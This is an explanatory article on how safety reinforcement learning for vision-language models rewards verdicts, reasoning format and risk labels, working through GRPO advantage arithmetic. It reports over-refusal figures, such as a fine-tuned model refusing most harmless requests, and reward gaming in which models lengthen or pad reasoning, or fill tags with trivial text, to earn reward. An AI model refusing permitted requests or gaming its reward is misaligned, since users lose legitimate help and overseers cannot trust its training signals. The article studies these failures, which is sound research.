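# Rewarding reasoning structure and rationale quality in safety reinforcement learning for vision-language models

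## What safety reinforcement learning rewards, and why rationales were added

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and, increasingly, plan the actions of household robots. A VLM that complies with every request will sometimes help with something dangerous, so developers train it to decide when to refuse. Many now do this with reinforcement learning. The model generates several outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

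The simplest reward, called a verdict reward, depends only on the model's decision. It is 1 if the model complied with a harmless request or refused a harmful one, and 0 otherwise. More recent training runs also score the rationale, the reasoning the model writes before its decision. Different runs reward the right format, correct risk labels, naming or locating the hazard, citing the rule the hazard breaks, or a good score from a judge model. A recurring question in this literature is whether these rewards improve decisions or mostly teach the model to write reasoning that fits a template.

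### Requests that only the picture makes dangerous

The request "heat the food in the microwave" is harmless if the picture shows the food in a ceramic bowl, but it is a fire hazard if the bowl is metal. A model that goes by the words alone has to get one of the two cases wrong. The example comes from *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a safeguard that checks household robots' instructions against the scene in front of them. The paper describes two typical failures, in which a model either overlooks the small detail that matters or flags any microwave as hazardous regardless of what is inside.

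Four benchmarks for this kind of judgement come up again and again:

- FigStep tests whether a model still refuses a harmful request when the attacker writes it into the image as text; *VLSBench* (2024) puts the underlying set at 500 such images.
- SIUO, from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), tests whether a model notices danger when image and text are each harmless alone, as with a view down from a rooftop and a request to encourage exploring new worlds.
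- MSSBench, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Situational Safety*, tests whether the answer changes with the scene, by pairing one request (how to practise running, say) with a safe image (a walkway) and an unsafe one (a cliff edge).
- MOSSBench, from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MOSSBench*, tests over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with 300 harmless cases that contain something alarming, such as a dinosaur sculpture in an exhibit.

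Models used to do badly when the danger was only in the picture. Of the eight that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2024, the best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which responded correctly in 94.8% of the safe chat cases and 43.5% of the unsafe ones. Newer models do much better. When Lu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro on MSSBench scenes, it flagged 85.5% of the unsafe ones and 10.5% of the safe ones. (The comparison is loose. Lu and colleagues set the model to look for risks, while Zhou and colleagues left it to raise them unprompted.)

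### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

The models in this literature usually write a rationale inside think tags, then a reply to the user inside answer tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used this layout for its text models and added a format reward, which rewards the required tags regardless of what they contain.

One way to teach such outputs is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make each successive word of example outputs more likely. The model learns to imitate the example rationales, but *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this procedure does not evaluate whether the reasoning is correct or safe.

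Reinforcement learning does score what the model itself writes. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. One update works like this:

1. For a single prompt (here, the picture plus the request), the current model samples a group of $G$ complete outputs, or rollouts. Rong and colleagues sample 8 per prompt; DeepSeek-AI sampled 16.
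2. A rule or a judge model gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm computes the group's mean reward $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, and converts each reward into an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/(s + \delta)$. The tiny constant $\delta$ only prevents division by zero.
4. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. Two brakes keep the step small: a cap on how much credit a change in probability can earn, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

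Suppose the picture shows the metal bowl and the model samples four rollouts. The first refuses because metal can spark in a microwave. The second refuses because microwaves are dangerous. The third complies. The fourth refuses and gives no reason. The verdict rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each refusal an advantage of about +0.58 and the rollout that complied about −1.73.

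The update pushes the one mistake down three times as hard as it pushes each correct answer up, which seems sensible. But the refusal that cites the metal and the refusal that cites microwaves in general both get +0.58. The second refusal's reasoning will lead to a wrong refusal when the bowl is ceramic. A ceramic-bowl prompt elsewhere in the training data can correct this, though only if the model sometimes complies with that prompt, as the next case shows.

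### When all the rollouts agree

If all four rollouts refuse, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. The same happens when the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0. Within the group, GRPO therefore assigns the same advantages to a prompt that the model has mastered as to one that it always gets wrong.

How often does this happen? Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the formula. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ independent rollouts contains both safe and unsafe ones is

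$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With eight rollouts and $p = 0.5$, more than 99% of groups are mixed. The share falls to about 34% at $p = 0.95$ and about 8% at $p = 0.99$. The formula is symmetric, so a model that gives the safe answer only 5% of the time also gets a mixed group about 34% of the time. For that model, the missing signal seriously hinders training.

Chen and colleagues then trained text-only reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on harmful prompts, using plain GRPO with a binary safety reward. In half of the groups of eight responses, every response was unsafe, and these groups contributed nothing to the update. On the hard prompts, the rate of unsafe responses stayed high throughout training, while the unsafe responses grew more varied in meaning.

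They attribute the growing variety to extra terms that usually accompany GRPO and remain active when the advantages vanish. One is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, with weight $\lambda_{KL}$. Another is an entropy bonus, with weight $\lambda_H$, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more outputs. If every response within reach is unsafe and earns the same reward, the optimal policy raises each response's probability under the reference model to the power $\alpha = \lambda_{KL}/(\lambda_{KL}+\lambda_H)$ and rescales. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, which makes $\alpha$ one half, so an unsafe response that was nine times as likely as another ends up only three times as likely. The model explores, but nothing steers it towards a refusal. This spreading depends on the entropy bonus, which Rong and colleagues switched off when they trained VLMs,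 so it need not occur in their runs. Tied rewards can occur in any run, although Chen and colleagues measured their frequency only in text models.

Breaking the ties was not enough. On Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO reduced the average safety error (harmful-response rates on three benchmarks, averaged with over-refusal on a fourth) from 19.57% to 15.52%. Three existing methods for repairing vanished advantages ended slightly worse than plain GRPO, at 16.09% to 16.54%. Chen and colleagues' method, which combines several changes, reached 1.88%. One change, a filter that drops the rollouts whose advantages differ least within the group, reduced the error to 5.16% on its own. Another trains the model on safe reference answers. The full method without these references reached 4.68%, so most of the gain came without them, though adding them more than halved the remaining error. ThinkSafe, a supervised method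 that also trains on safe reference answers, reached 4.50% without reinforcement learning.

A simpler response to ties is to discard them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains text models on mathematics with a GRPO variant that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect sample. This keeps uninformative groups out of the update, but it does not help the model with prompts it always fails.

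### Three reasons to reward the rationale

The most direct reason follows from the arithmetic of ties. A rationale reward can rank rollouts that share a verdict. Let a small bonus of 0.1 go to the rollout that names the metal bowl:

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1 (verdict only) | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (verdict only) | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
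| 1.1, 1, 0, 1 (bonus, mixed verdicts) | 0.775 | 0.449 | +0.72, +0.50, −1.72, +0.50 |
| 1.1, 1, 1, 1 (bonus, tied verdicts) | 1.025 | 0.043 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

The bonus changes the advantages only slightly in the mixed group but determines them entirely in the tied group. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, a bonus of 0.1 produces an advantage as large as the one a wrong verdict produced in the first row, and a bonus of 0.001 would do nearly the same. Training now pushes down three correct refusals because their reasoning lacked whatever the bonus measures. Giving the rationale term a small weight therefore does not ensure that its influence is small, and that influence grows as the model's verdicts become more uniform.

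Groups in which every rollout is wrong pose a harder problem. If all four rollouts comply despite the metal bowl in the picture and one of them mentions the metal, the bonus gives that rollout an advantage of +1.73, and the update makes a dangerous answer more likely because its reasoning contained a true observation. Rewarding the rationale only when the verdict is right avoids this, but the group then scores 0, 0, 0, 0 again, so the signal disappears on exactly the prompts where it was needed.

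Another reason to reward rationales is to credit good steps. A reward for the verdict alone doesn't identify which part of a long rationale helped. *DeepSeekMath* compared one reward per output with a separate reward at the end of each reasoning step, where each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. A model with 1.3 billion parameters did better with the step rewards on two mathematics benchmarks. I think this supports rewarding rationales in safety training less than it first appears to, because Rong and colleagues and Lu and colleagues combine their scores for intermediate steps into a single number for the whole rollout. A correct step then raises the probability of everything around it, including the bad steps.

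DeepSeek-AI rewarded its DeepSeek-R1-Zero model only for correct answers and correct format, not for the content of its reasoning, on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model will rarely guess the numerical answer to a competition problem, so a correct answer is decent evidence of sound reasoning. A safety verdict, however, has only two possible values, so random guessing earns the reward half the time on balanced data, and a model that refuses for a bad reason still earns it on every harmful prompt. A correct verdict is therefore much weaker evidence of sound reasoning, which is probably the best argument for assessing the rationale too.

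The remaining reason for adding rationales is to make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. DeepSeek-AI justified its think tags partly because they make the reasoning easier to interpret and analyse afterwards. Rong and colleagues want intermediate judgements that a program can check, and Lu and colleagues want each safety decision to be traceable to something in the image. For an operator who has to work out why a robot refused to heat lunch, "the bowl is metal" is more useful than "this may be unsafe", but only if it is true and contributed to the refusal.

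More reasoning about safety also does not reliably lead to better decisions. When Zhou and colleagues (2024) had models reason explicitly about safety, the models' average accuracy rose, but they also became over-sensitive in safe situations.

### Three questions to keep apart

The four benchmarks above mainly measure whether a model is right to comply or refuse. No single one is enough, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on FigStep, while one that complies with everything scores perfectly on MOSSBench and 50% on MSSBench. Rong and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard, a set of image-and-text safety examples, raised the FigStep safety score of the 4B version of Qwen3-VL-Thinking from 88.08 to 96.32 out of 100. It also raised the model's refusal rate on the harmless requests in MOSSBench from 27% to 98.33%.

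A model can correctly judge a scene unsafe but name the wrong danger. Lu and colleagues tested this on 512 unsafe household scenes, measuring how often a model flagged a risk and how often its explanation matched the actual hazard. GPT-4o-mini flagged 88.04% of the scenes and explained 39.41% correctly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged almost the same share, 87.45%, but explained 60.98% correctly. A judge model decided whether each explanation matched, so the explanation figures include its errors, but these are unlikely to account for GPT-4o-mini's 49-point gap. GPT-4o-mini also flagged 55.15% of the harmless scenes, which suggests that many of its correct verdicts came from a general tendency to flag scenes as unsafe.

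A rationale can be accurate and still play no part in the decision. Researchers can test for this by changing one element and checking whether the decision changes. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with images. When every image in MSSBench was replaced with a blank one, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 52.29% to 52.27%, and that of three other models changed by about a third of a percentage point or less. All four models complied with nearly every request with or without the image, which is why they scored close to 50%. Such a model might describe the image accurately in its rationale, but that description could not have determined its answer. Testing the rationale itself requires altering the reasoning while keeping the image and request fixed.

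## Correct format: think tags and answer tags

The simplest format reward, $F$, is 1 if the output has the required tags in the required order and 0 otherwise. In the example of the metal bowl in the microwave, an output with "metal can spark" inside its think tags and a refusal inside its answer tags gets $F = 1$. So does an output with only a full stop inside its think tags and heating instructions inside its answer tags.

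Developers differ in how much structure they require. *SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks only that both pairs of tags are present. Rong and colleagues use a prompt that tells the model to caption the image, judge the image, judge the text, judge the two together and then summarise. The three judgements must appear in that order, each in its own labelled tag, before the final answer. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard model, a separate VLM that labels another model's inputs and outputs as harmful or unharmful. Because the guard model doesn't reply to a user, it writes its labels inside result tags.

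### What the tags are for

There is a good, mostly practical case for format rewards, because a program has to find content before it can reward it. Rong and colleagues decide whether a reply is a refusal by searching for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe". A careful rationale will often contain those words even when the model goes on to help ("the bowl is ceramic, so this is not unsafe"), so the search makes sense only if the program can separate the reply from the rationale. The tags mark where each one begins and ends. They also let a program find the risk label when a reward depends on it, or when a guard model's label decides whether a message goes through.

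A model that stops using the expected answer format can also appear to have lost ability. When Rong and colleagues fine-tuned the 4B version of Qwen3-VL-Thinking on VLGuard, its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 87.70 to 16.60. Guessing would have scored about 50. They attribute the drop to the model drifting from the answer format that such benchmarks expect and to overfitting on safety data. Refusals probably account for some of it too, since the fine-tuned model refused nearly every harmless request in MOSSBench. After their own reinforcement learning run, which enforced a format, the model scored 87.40 on POPE.

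### Four formulas

The format check is much the same across papers, but the formulas that include it differ. *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks tool calls rather than think tags. Its model can call a tool that zooms in on part of the image, and $F$ records whether the call is well formed.

| Form | Source | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Added term | Yi and colleagues | $S_r + S_a + \lambda F$ |
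| Gate | Rong and colleagues | $F \times (0.5\,T + 0.5\,B)$ |
| Conditional term | Xu and colleagues | $0.3\,E + 0.1\,F E + 0.6\,J$ |
| Gate with length | Liu and colleagues | $\big(F\,(0.5\,P + 0.5\,Q) - 1\big) / \min(\ell, \beta)^2$ |

$S_r$ and $S_a$ are a judge model's scores for the reasoning and the answer. $T$ is the score for the risk labels in the rationale, and $B$ is the score for the decision to help or refuse. $E$ is 1 if the zoomed region matches an annotated hazard, and $J$ is 1 if a judge model accepts the explanation. $P$ and $Q$ are 1 if the guard model correctly labels the user's prompt and the other model's response. $\ell$ is the length of the reasoning, scaled to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a cap on it.

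### When the format term cancels

To see what an added term can teach, take the simplest case, a verdict reward $V_i$ plus $\lambda F_i$. If every rollout in the group has the right tags, then $F_i = 1$ throughout and

$$r_i - \bar r = (V_i + \lambda) - (\bar V + \lambda) = V_i - \bar V.$$

The standard deviation does not change either, so the advantages are exactly those of the verdict reward alone, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The gate gives the same result because it multiplies every reward by 1. A model that always formats correctly therefore learns nothing more about layout or safety from either form.

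The format term affects training again as soon as one rollout breaks the format. Suppose eight rollouts all reach the right verdict, but one omits a closing tag. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, for any positive $\lambda$, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A format reward therefore remains useful as protection against drift, but it cannot improve the decisions of a model that already writes its tags.

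The two forms differ when no rollout has the right tags. The added term is 0 for every rollout, so it cancels again and the model keeps learning from its verdicts. Under the gate, every reward is 0, so the model learns nothing. Learning is still slow when the model only occasionally gets the tags right. If it gets them right 10% of the time and the verdict right half the time, independently, only 5% of its rollouts get a nonzero reward, and about two in three groups of eight still carry no signal.

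A gate therefore suits a model that can nearly always produce the layout before reinforcement learning starts. Liu and colleagues ensure this by first fine-tuning their model on 123,000 examples with written-out reasoning. Rong and colleagues start from models that already reason before answering, and they specify the layout in the prompt.

### Wrong answers in the right tags

In the next group, both the tags and the verdicts vary. The picture shows the metal bowl, so refusing is correct, and $\lambda$ is 1.

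| Rollout | Verdict | Format | Added reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, with tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Complies, with tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Refuses, without tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Complies, without tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the added form, a correct refusal without tags ties with a dangerous answer that has them, and the update changes neither. A smaller weight separates them. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the refusal gets +0.78 and the dangerous answer gets −0.78. The gate has no such weight, and it pushes down a sensible refusal without tags exactly as much as a dangerous answer. This is harsh, since an untagged refusal does the user no harm.

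The gate never rewards a wrong verdict. A wrong rollout gets zero, the lowest gated reward, so it can never score above its group's average. The added form can reinforce mistakes, as any bonus can, when every verdict in the group is wrong. If all four rollouts tell the user to heat the metal bowl and two of them have the right tags, those two get +1 each. This teaches the model the layout on prompts it cannot yet judge, but it also gives some reinforcement to whatever else those two rollouts contain.

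The effect is stronger if the verdict reward also depends on the tags. *To Think or Not To Think* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives one point for format and one for accuracy, and reads the answer from inside the answer tags. Under that rule, the untagged refusal in the table also loses its accuracy point. The rewards become 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Training now reinforces the dangerous answer in the right tags, even though the group contained two correct refusals.

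It is an open question whether the gate or an added format term works better for safety. Rong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues kept the gate in every experiment while testing other parts of their rewards, and Yi and colleagues did not isolate the format term in their ablations. Judging by the arithmetic, the gate is better for a model that already formats well, and a small added term is better for one that does not.

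### Paying for a tool call only when it finds something

Xu and colleagues make the format term positive only if the zoom call is valid and the cropped region matches a hazard. Without the second condition, a model could earn reward by repeatedly zooming in on empty wall with well-formed calls.

The format term may be almost redundant. If a malformed call produces no crop, then any crop that matches a hazard must come from a valid call. $FE$ then always equals $E$, and the reward simplifies to $0.4E + 0.6J$. The format term would only raise the weight on finding the hazard from 0.3 to 0.4. That would fit Xu and colleagues' finding that removing this term reduced accuracy the least of the three.

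They also report that the frequency of tool calls levelled off during training, and credit the format term with preventing excessive calls. The evidence for this is thin, and a term that gives at most 0.1 per output offers little reason to call the tool endlessly anyway.

They compute the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, so a format term with a small weight has only a small influence. In the tied group of four described earlier, the rollout with the bonus of 0.1 would get an advantage of 0.075 instead of 1.73.

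### Adding length: GuardReasoner-VL

Liu and colleagues start from a plain gate. The guard model has two labels to get right, each worth half a point, and a broken layout forfeits both. They then subtract 1, so that a perfect output scores 0 and everything else is negative, and divide by the square of the reasoning's length:

$$r = \frac{F\,(0.5\,P + 0.5\,Q) - 1}{\min(\ell, \beta)^2}.$$

If both labels are right, the reward is 0 at any length. If one label is wrong, the reward is −12.5 at $\ell = 0.2$, −2 at $\ell = 0.5$ and −0.5 at $\ell = 1$ (with the cap $\beta$ set to 1). The penalty for a mistake shrinks as the reasoning before it gets longer, because Liu and colleagues think a failing model should try thinking for longer.

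When every rollout in a group is wrong, the formula can still rank them, since different lengths break the tie. Such groups must be common in their training, because they kept only examples that the fine-tuned model had got wrong in all four attempts, and made some harder by merging two examples into one. But the formula does not distinguish useful reasoning from padding. For example, suppose one rollout is fully correct and three get one label wrong, at lengths 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The advantages are +0.73 for the correct rollout and −1.71, +0.34 and +0.64 for the others, so the longest wrong rollout is reinforced almost as strongly as the correct one.

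Lowering the cap removes most of this. In a second version, Eco, Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1/6, so reasoning beyond a sixth of the maximum length gets no further discount. All three wrong rollouts in the example would then score −18, and the advantages would return to the gate's values of +1.73 for the correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one.

The training curves match the formula. The 7B model with $\beta = 1$ kept lengthening its responses to earn more reward, while the Eco version lengthened them slightly and then stopped. The scores differed little. Liu and colleagues measure F1, which combines how many harmful items the model catches with how many of its alarms are justified:

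| Model | F1, $\beta = 1$ | F1, Eco | Output tokens, $\beta = 1$ | Output tokens, Eco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 77.65 | 77.27 | 213 | 187 |
| 7B | 78.33 | 77.22 | 208 | 180 |

The longer reasoning added 0.4 to 1.1 points. Removing the length term also lowered F1 on detecting harmful prompts, so the incentive to think longer seems to have helped a little, despite the loophole.

The headline gain is much larger. The 7B model beat the runner-up by 19.27 F1 points, averaged over the two labelling tasks. But the runner-up was the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with prompting alone, so the gap measures the effect of the whole training pipeline and doesn't isolate the format gate. The supervised stage gives a more useful comparison, because fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning beat fine-tuning on the same kind of data with labels only. This is direct evidence that writing reasoning before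 a label can help on a safety task. However, GPT-4o wrote that reasoning after being given the correct label, so the model may have gained as much from a stronger model's explanations as from reasoning before answering.

### Rewarding format and nothing else

Alongside the safety experiments in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 2B version of Qwen3-VL to answer questions about charts with a reward for format alone. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. A judge model's scores for the outputs declined compared with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

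They also computed the accuracy gained per unit of reward gained, which was 0.172 for the format-only reward and between 0.724 and 0.769 for rewards that check the answer. This comparison is less informative than the 4.7 and the 1.1, because a reward that includes accuracy is bound to rise with accuracy, so a high ratio is close to automatic. The model may have learned the layout almost perfectly, but this hardly helped it read charts.

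This result comes from one small model on one task, and Yao and colleagues describe their work beyond safety questions as ongoing. Still, the result fits the derivation above. A format-only reward gives the same score to right and wrong answers in the same tags, so any gain in accuracy has to come from something else, perhaps from the thinking the model does inside the tags.

### Does the compelled thinking help?

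Perhaps, then, the format reward earns its place indirectly, by making the model reason before it answers. Li and colleagues tested this on general visual tasks. They trained the 2B and 7B versions of Qwen2-VL with GRPO, without any supervised stage, in several ways:

- **Think first.** The prompt asks for thinking in think tags and then an answer in answer tags, and the reward is format plus accuracy.
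- **Answer first.** The model answers and then writes a brief justification, for the same two rewards.
- **No thinking.** The prompt asks for the answer directly. There is no format reward, and the output earns its point only if it matches the correct answer exactly, so a single word of reasoning forfeits it.

| Task | Model | Think first | Answer first | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions (CVBench) | 2B | 70.36 | 73.65 | 76.76 |
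| | 7B | 80.36 | 81.61 | 80.67 |
| Visual puzzles (PuzzleVQA) | 2B | 52.50 | 64.70 | 70.85 |
| | 7B | 66.60 | 80.45 | 80.65 |
| Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 2B | 44.90 | 48.50 | 48.80 |
| | 7B | 64.60 | 62.00 | 59.10 |
| Harder mathematics (MathVision) | 2B | 16.45 | 14.80 | 13.49 |
| | 7B | 21.71 | 21.71 | 18.09 |

Thinking before answering gave clearly better results on mathematics with the 7B model. On the spatial questions and puzzles it gave worse results at both model sizes, by 14 points or more on the puzzles. On image classification, the 2B model averaged 81.25% over eleven datasets with thinking and 84.39% without. Training the 2B model for the spatial questions took 599 minutes with thinking and 139 without.

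The no-thinking condition changes the prompt, the format reward and the strictness of the accuracy check, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. The answer-first condition is a cleaner comparison because it keeps both rewards. The model still produces reasoning, but too late to affect the answer. Answering first beat thinking first on the spatial questions and the puzzles at both sizes, which suggests that thinking before answering hurt performance on these tasks.

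Li and colleagues also gave an empty pair of think tags at test time to models trained to think first, so that they had to answer immediately. The models' scores on the spatial questions and puzzles improved, but remained well below those of models trained without thinking. Some of the damage therefore occurs at test time and some during training.

The outputs contain clues about why. The 2B model mostly wrote trivial reasoning that contributed nothing to its answer but would still have earned the full format reward. The 7B model sometimes reached one answer in its think tags and gave a different one in its answer tags. When the two differed, the one in the answer tags was correct much more often.

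In another variant, the prompt asked the model to decide whether the problem needed thinking, and the format reward was 1 for either layout. By the cancellation argument, the format reward does not favor either layout as long as the model uses only those two, so only the accuracy reward affects the choice. On each task, the models converged to always thinking or never thinking, generally whichever had worked better. On mathematics, the 2B model stopped thinking and the 7B model continued to think.

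In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) took three VLMs trained to reason, interrupted their reasoning at commas, full stops and line breaks, and made them answer immediately. As the models completed more of their reasoning, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on seeing detail, it ended more than 2% below its peak, which nearly erased the gain from reasoning.

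They then had GPT-5 sort the mistakes of one of these models, Vision-R1. Misread images made up 55.23% of the errors and faulty logic 33.05%. Tian and colleagues estimate that stopping earlier would have corrected 32.35% of the misreadings. That figure is generous, as they acknowledge, because a mistake counts as correctable if any of many stopping points gives the right answer, and a model that keeps changing its answer will often reach the right one by luck. They trace the decline to attention. As the model writes more, it gives less weight to the image and more to its own earlier words. Showing the model the image again at intervals improved accuracy by about 1.5%.

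Tian and colleagues keep the format reward and add a reward for perceiving the image correctly. During training, a program stops the reasoning at 20 random points and asks the model whether a claim about the image is true. The total reward is accuracy plus format plus 0.1 times the score on these claims. The claim score counts only if the final answer is right, because otherwise the model could raise it by keeping its reasoning very short. The resulting 7B model averaged 63.1 on four general benchmarks, compared with 59.9 for Vision-R1. Its accuracy kept rising to the end of its reasoning, so long reasoning need not make a VLM lose track of the image. Early in training, however, the claim score dropped sharply, and Tian and colleagues suspect that the accuracy and format rewards dominated learning then.

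### How much of this applies to safety decisions

In some ways safety resembles the tasks where thinking hurt performance. The verdict is one of two options, as in a small classification problem. It often depends on a visual detail, such as what the bowl is made of, and recognizing the danger from that detail takes only a short inference. The models are also similar in size. The safety models in this section have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues tested models with 2 and 7 billion. These similarities suggest that a 3B safety model rewarded for filling its think tags would fill them with something trivial.

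There are good reasons to hesitate, though. Rong and colleagues started from models that their developers had already trained to reason, but Li and colleagues did not. A safety decision also requires the model to connect the object it sees with the request and with what would happen next. Writing out that connection may help, as Liu and colleagues' supervised comparison suggests. Neither general study measured over-refusal, which explicit reasoning made worse in Zhou and colleagues' 2024 tests.

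The no-thinking recipe does not transfer directly either, because its exact-match reward works for a class name or a guard model's label but not for a reply that should explain the danger of the metal bowl and suggest a ceramic one. The variant that lets the model choose whether to think would be easier to adapt. A developer could give $F = 1$ for a reply with or without thinking, keep the verdict reward, and see which format the model ends up using on paired safe and unsafe scenes.

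## Correct risk labels inside the reasoning

A format reward checks only that the tags are present, not what they contain. SafeGRPO, which Rong and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, has the model write, inside the tags, three labels that a program can mark right or wrong. Before replying about the microwave, the model must label whether the picture is safe, whether the request is safe, and whether the two are safe together. For the metal bowl, the correct labels are safe, safe and unsafe. For the ceramic bowl, all three are safe.

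Each of these is an intermediate label, a claim inside the rationale that has a fixed place and a few allowed values, one of which the training data marks as correct. The verdict is what the reply then does for the user, and it can contradict the label. For example, a model can label the combination unsafe and still explain how to heat the bowl. The labels that GuardReasoner-VL writes are its output, so they count as verdicts here. The prose around the labels describes the picture and argues from it, so a program cannot check it against a stored value.

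### Why the combination gets its own label

A photograph and a request can each be safe alone but unsafe together, so labeling the two separately is not enough. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly models do on such pairs. The dataset contains 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written requests. Human annotators graded the photograph alone, the request alone and the pair as safe, unsafe or borderline, where borderline content touches on a harmful topic without malicious intent.

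When the picture, the request and the pair were all unsafe, the models classified the pair correctly about 90% of the time. When a safe picture and a safe request made an unsafe pair, as with the metal bowl, their accuracy was between 20% and 55%. In 34% of the mistakes about pairs, the model had judged both the picture and the request correctly. Rewarding only those two labels would not have penalized these mistakes.

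Three binary labels allow eight patterns, but not all of them occur. For example, an unsafe request makes the pair unsafe whatever the picture shows. *HoliSafe* (2025), a dataset for safety training and testing, uses five patterns. The number of patterns limits how many different rationales a model needs to earn full marks.

### Where the correct labels come from

To score the labels that their five-step prompt requires, Rong and colleagues built SafeTag-VL-3K, a set of 3,000 pairs of images and requests. For each pair, GPT-5 rated the safety of the image, the text and their combination from 0 to 10, and rated its certainty in each judgement on the same scale. Rong and colleagues took the labels from the safety scores and used the certainty scores to filter out pairs that GPT-5 was unsure about. Volunteers checked a random subset. Rong and colleagues report high agreement with the volunteers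 but give no percentage, and they argue that the task is simple enough for GPT-5 to replace human labellers.

The results in *VLSU* make that argument look optimistic. GPT-5 correctly classified 81.6% of its pairs as safe or unsafe (counting borderline as safe), while individual human annotators agreed with the majority 94.3% of the time. Palaskar and colleagues designed their pairs to be hard, and the certainty filter should remove some of GPT-5's mistakes, so the labels in SafeTag-VL-3K are probably more than 81.6% accurate, though nobody has published their actual accuracy.

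A mistake in the joint label does the most damage. Suppose GPT-5 marks a harmless pair as unsafe. A rollout that labels the pair safe and helps the user then gets the lowest possible score, while a refusal whose labels match GPT-5's gets the highest. Training on that pair then teaches over-refusal, and the reward can't reveal the problem.

The filter probably has a drawback too. The pairs that leave GPT-5 unsure are likely to be the borderline ones, and removing them gives the model little practice where over-refusal is worst. When Palaskar and colleagues instructed Gemini 1.5 to be harmless, it refused 34.7% of safe requests and 62.4% of borderline ones.

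### The reward in each case

If the layout passes the format gate, the reward is the average of two scores. The tag score $T$ is 1 if all three labels are right and 0.5 if the joint label is right but both single labels are wrong. The behaviour score $B$ is 1 if the joint label is right and the reply refuses an unsafe pair or helps with a safe one. Both scores are 0 if the joint label is wrong.

These are the possible outcomes for the metal bowl when the layout is correct, leaving aside rollouts that get exactly one single label right:

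| Image label | Text label | Joint label | Reply | $T$ | $B$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | unsafe | refuses | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | refuses | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| safe | safe | unsafe | complies | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | complies | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| safe | safe | safe | refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| safe | safe | safe | complies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

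The single labels account for at most 0.25 of the reward. The other 0.75 depends on the joint label and the reply, which express nearly the same decision. Although the reward covers three labels and an action, it mostly scores the verdict and checks that the joint label and reply agree.

Because of the consistency check, a refusal that follows a wrong joint label gets a reward of 0, while instructions for heating the metal bowl get 0.5 if all the labels before them are right. In a group of four responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, the advantages are +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. Training therefore discourages the refusal most, even though it would have kept the user safe.

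Giving no reward to a refusal that follows a wrong label makes some sense. A model that calls the pair safe and then refuses has probably refused out of habit, and the same habit would produce a wrong refusal for the ceramic bowl. But this rule can also reinforce a dangerous reply. If three rollouts refuse after a wrong joint label and the fourth labels everything correctly and then complies, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. After normalization within the group, the dangerous reply gets +1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58. Such groups should be rare, because models usually act on the label they have just written, but a developer could prevent the problem by rewarding the labels only when the reply is also right.

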